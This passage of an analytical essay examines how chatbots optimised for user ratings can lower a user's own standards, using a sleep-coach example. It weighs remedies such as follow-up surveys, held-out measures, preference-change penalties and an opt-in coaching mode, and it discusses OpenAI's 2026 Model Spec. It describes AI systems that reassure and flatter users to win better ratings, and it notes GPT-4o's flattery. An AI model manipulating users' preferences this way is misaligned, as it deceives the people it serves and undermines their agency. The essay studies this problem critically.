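Better questions can reduce this problem. Anderson and colleagues recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks, among other things, how close a person's life is to her ideal. A coach could raise that score by lowering her ideal. Questions about regret have the same weakness, because a person who now expects less has less to regret. Asking about progress towards a goal is safer if the user writes the goal down at the start and the survey shows it to her again. But she may have dropped the goal for good reasons, so the survey should also ask whether she still cares about it, which would at least separate her earlier judgment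 from her later one.

The answers to follow-ups can also be sparse and biased, and it is intrusive to ask people about their marriages a month after they mentioned them to a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. Their reply is a good reason to measure long-term outcomes, but a weaker reason to train on them.

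They also describe a method that takes fewer resources. It scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether the reply invites the user to see another person's side. Lowering a user's standard wouldn't raise this score, because the score doesn't depend on her opinion. Researchers would still have to decide what a better life is and show that these features lead to one, so the method resembles privileged reward.

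### Held-out measures and penalties

A company can also keep some measures from affecting training, so that the AI system can't learn to influence them. It could train the sleep coach on ratings, but every few months use a vignette and a headband to check whether a sample of users now judge their sleep by a different standard.

The company can easily lose this protection. Suppose it tests 20 versions of the coach and releases the one that scores highest on the held-out measure. The measure is now a target, and the highest score will be partly due to luck. If all 20 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. Anderson and colleagues' plan to start training on follow-ups after validating them has a similar drawback, since the company would then need a new measure to check the results.

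Developers could instead penalise the system for changing its users' preferences, as in the 2022 recommender simulations by Carroll and three co-authors. In the sleep-coach example, reassuring the woman once and then advising her earned 86 points under real-time reward, compared with 60 for honest advice throughout. Suppose the company subtracts one point each day for every point by which the coach has lowered her standard. Her standard is 3 points lower on each of nine days, so the penalty totals 27 points. This reduces the plan's score to 59, one point below honest advice.

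But those ten days are also worth 59 by her original standard. In this example, the penalty turns real-time reward into initial reward, so it would also keep Charlie in his unhealthy patterns of thought. A smaller penalty would allow some influence, and the developer would have to decide how much.

The penalty also requires an estimate of what the user would have thought without the system. Data from people who don't use the coach could provide an average, but not an estimate for an individual user. A simple penalty also treats all changes in preferences alike, so it would penalize the system as much for leading a man to love long walks as for leading him to tolerate bad nights.

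### A mode for people who want to be challenged

In their main proposal, Anderson and colleagues leave part of the choice to the user. They argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, and keep the ordinary mode for work such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, the user would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. When the chatbot disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it.

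In this mode, the AI would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty on weak evidence. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role. Companies would disclose what each mode is optimised for and repeat the same tests after every major update to see whether the model had become more agreeable.

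The proposal's main strength is that users consent before the influence begins. By choosing a coach, a person tells the system something about how she wants to change, which the formulas in Carroll and colleagues' model can represent only indirectly. But because she can overrule the coach, her present self has the final say. Alice could switch roles when she wanted fast food, which is what she had asked her assistant to prevent. A compromise would be to let users set a waiting period, such as a day, before a switch takes effect.

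Anderson and colleagues keep the override to avoid paternalism, but they acknowledge that opt-in design doesn't remove it entirely. Defaults, labels and menu wording can still steer people. Heavy-handed guidance may also backfire, because people tend to resist it.

The people who most need the challenging mode may not choose it. The woman who is content with an 8, for example, sees no reason to switch it on. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic AI, so a challenging mode might attract only a minority. The proposal includes no trial, so it is too early to say whether people would use such a mode or benefit from it.

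### OpenAI's guidance for its models

OpenAI addresses some of these conflicts in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

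OpenAI defines faithfulness, the foundation of its approach, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Neither definition settles which view of "what matters" counts when a person's earlier and later views conflict.

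*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes closer to an answer. In it, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that he might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

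A sleep coach that followed this guidance could remind the woman that she had wanted to wake up rested, tell her that her sleep hadn't improved, and ask whether she still wanted to work on it. It would then accept her answer. This approach takes her earlier judgment seriously without letting it overrule her, and is probably the most defensible way to treat her once her standard has fallen.

But she has to reflect using the standard she now has, and if the coach has lowered it, thinking harder may only confirm her view that her nights are fine. The passage deals with haste and missing information, but not with the possibility that the model has changed what the user cares about. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is one of these easy cases, because most people will see it differently the next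 morning, while the woman may never change her mind about her nights.

OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. A record of the woman's first day would help the coach remind her of her original goal. But if most of the record dates from after the reassurance began, a model that infers her usual preferences from it will infer the lowered ones.

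Under another default, the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective. It shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules, so the woman could presumably still ask for only encouragement. Unlike in the ten-day example, she would know what she had asked for.

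OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and is exploring new training methods to teach them its values. Whether those methods work will depend partly on what else the training rewards. When users rate reassurance above honest advice, a model trained both to follow the Spec and to raise users' ratings would face the pressure that OpenAI believes contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.
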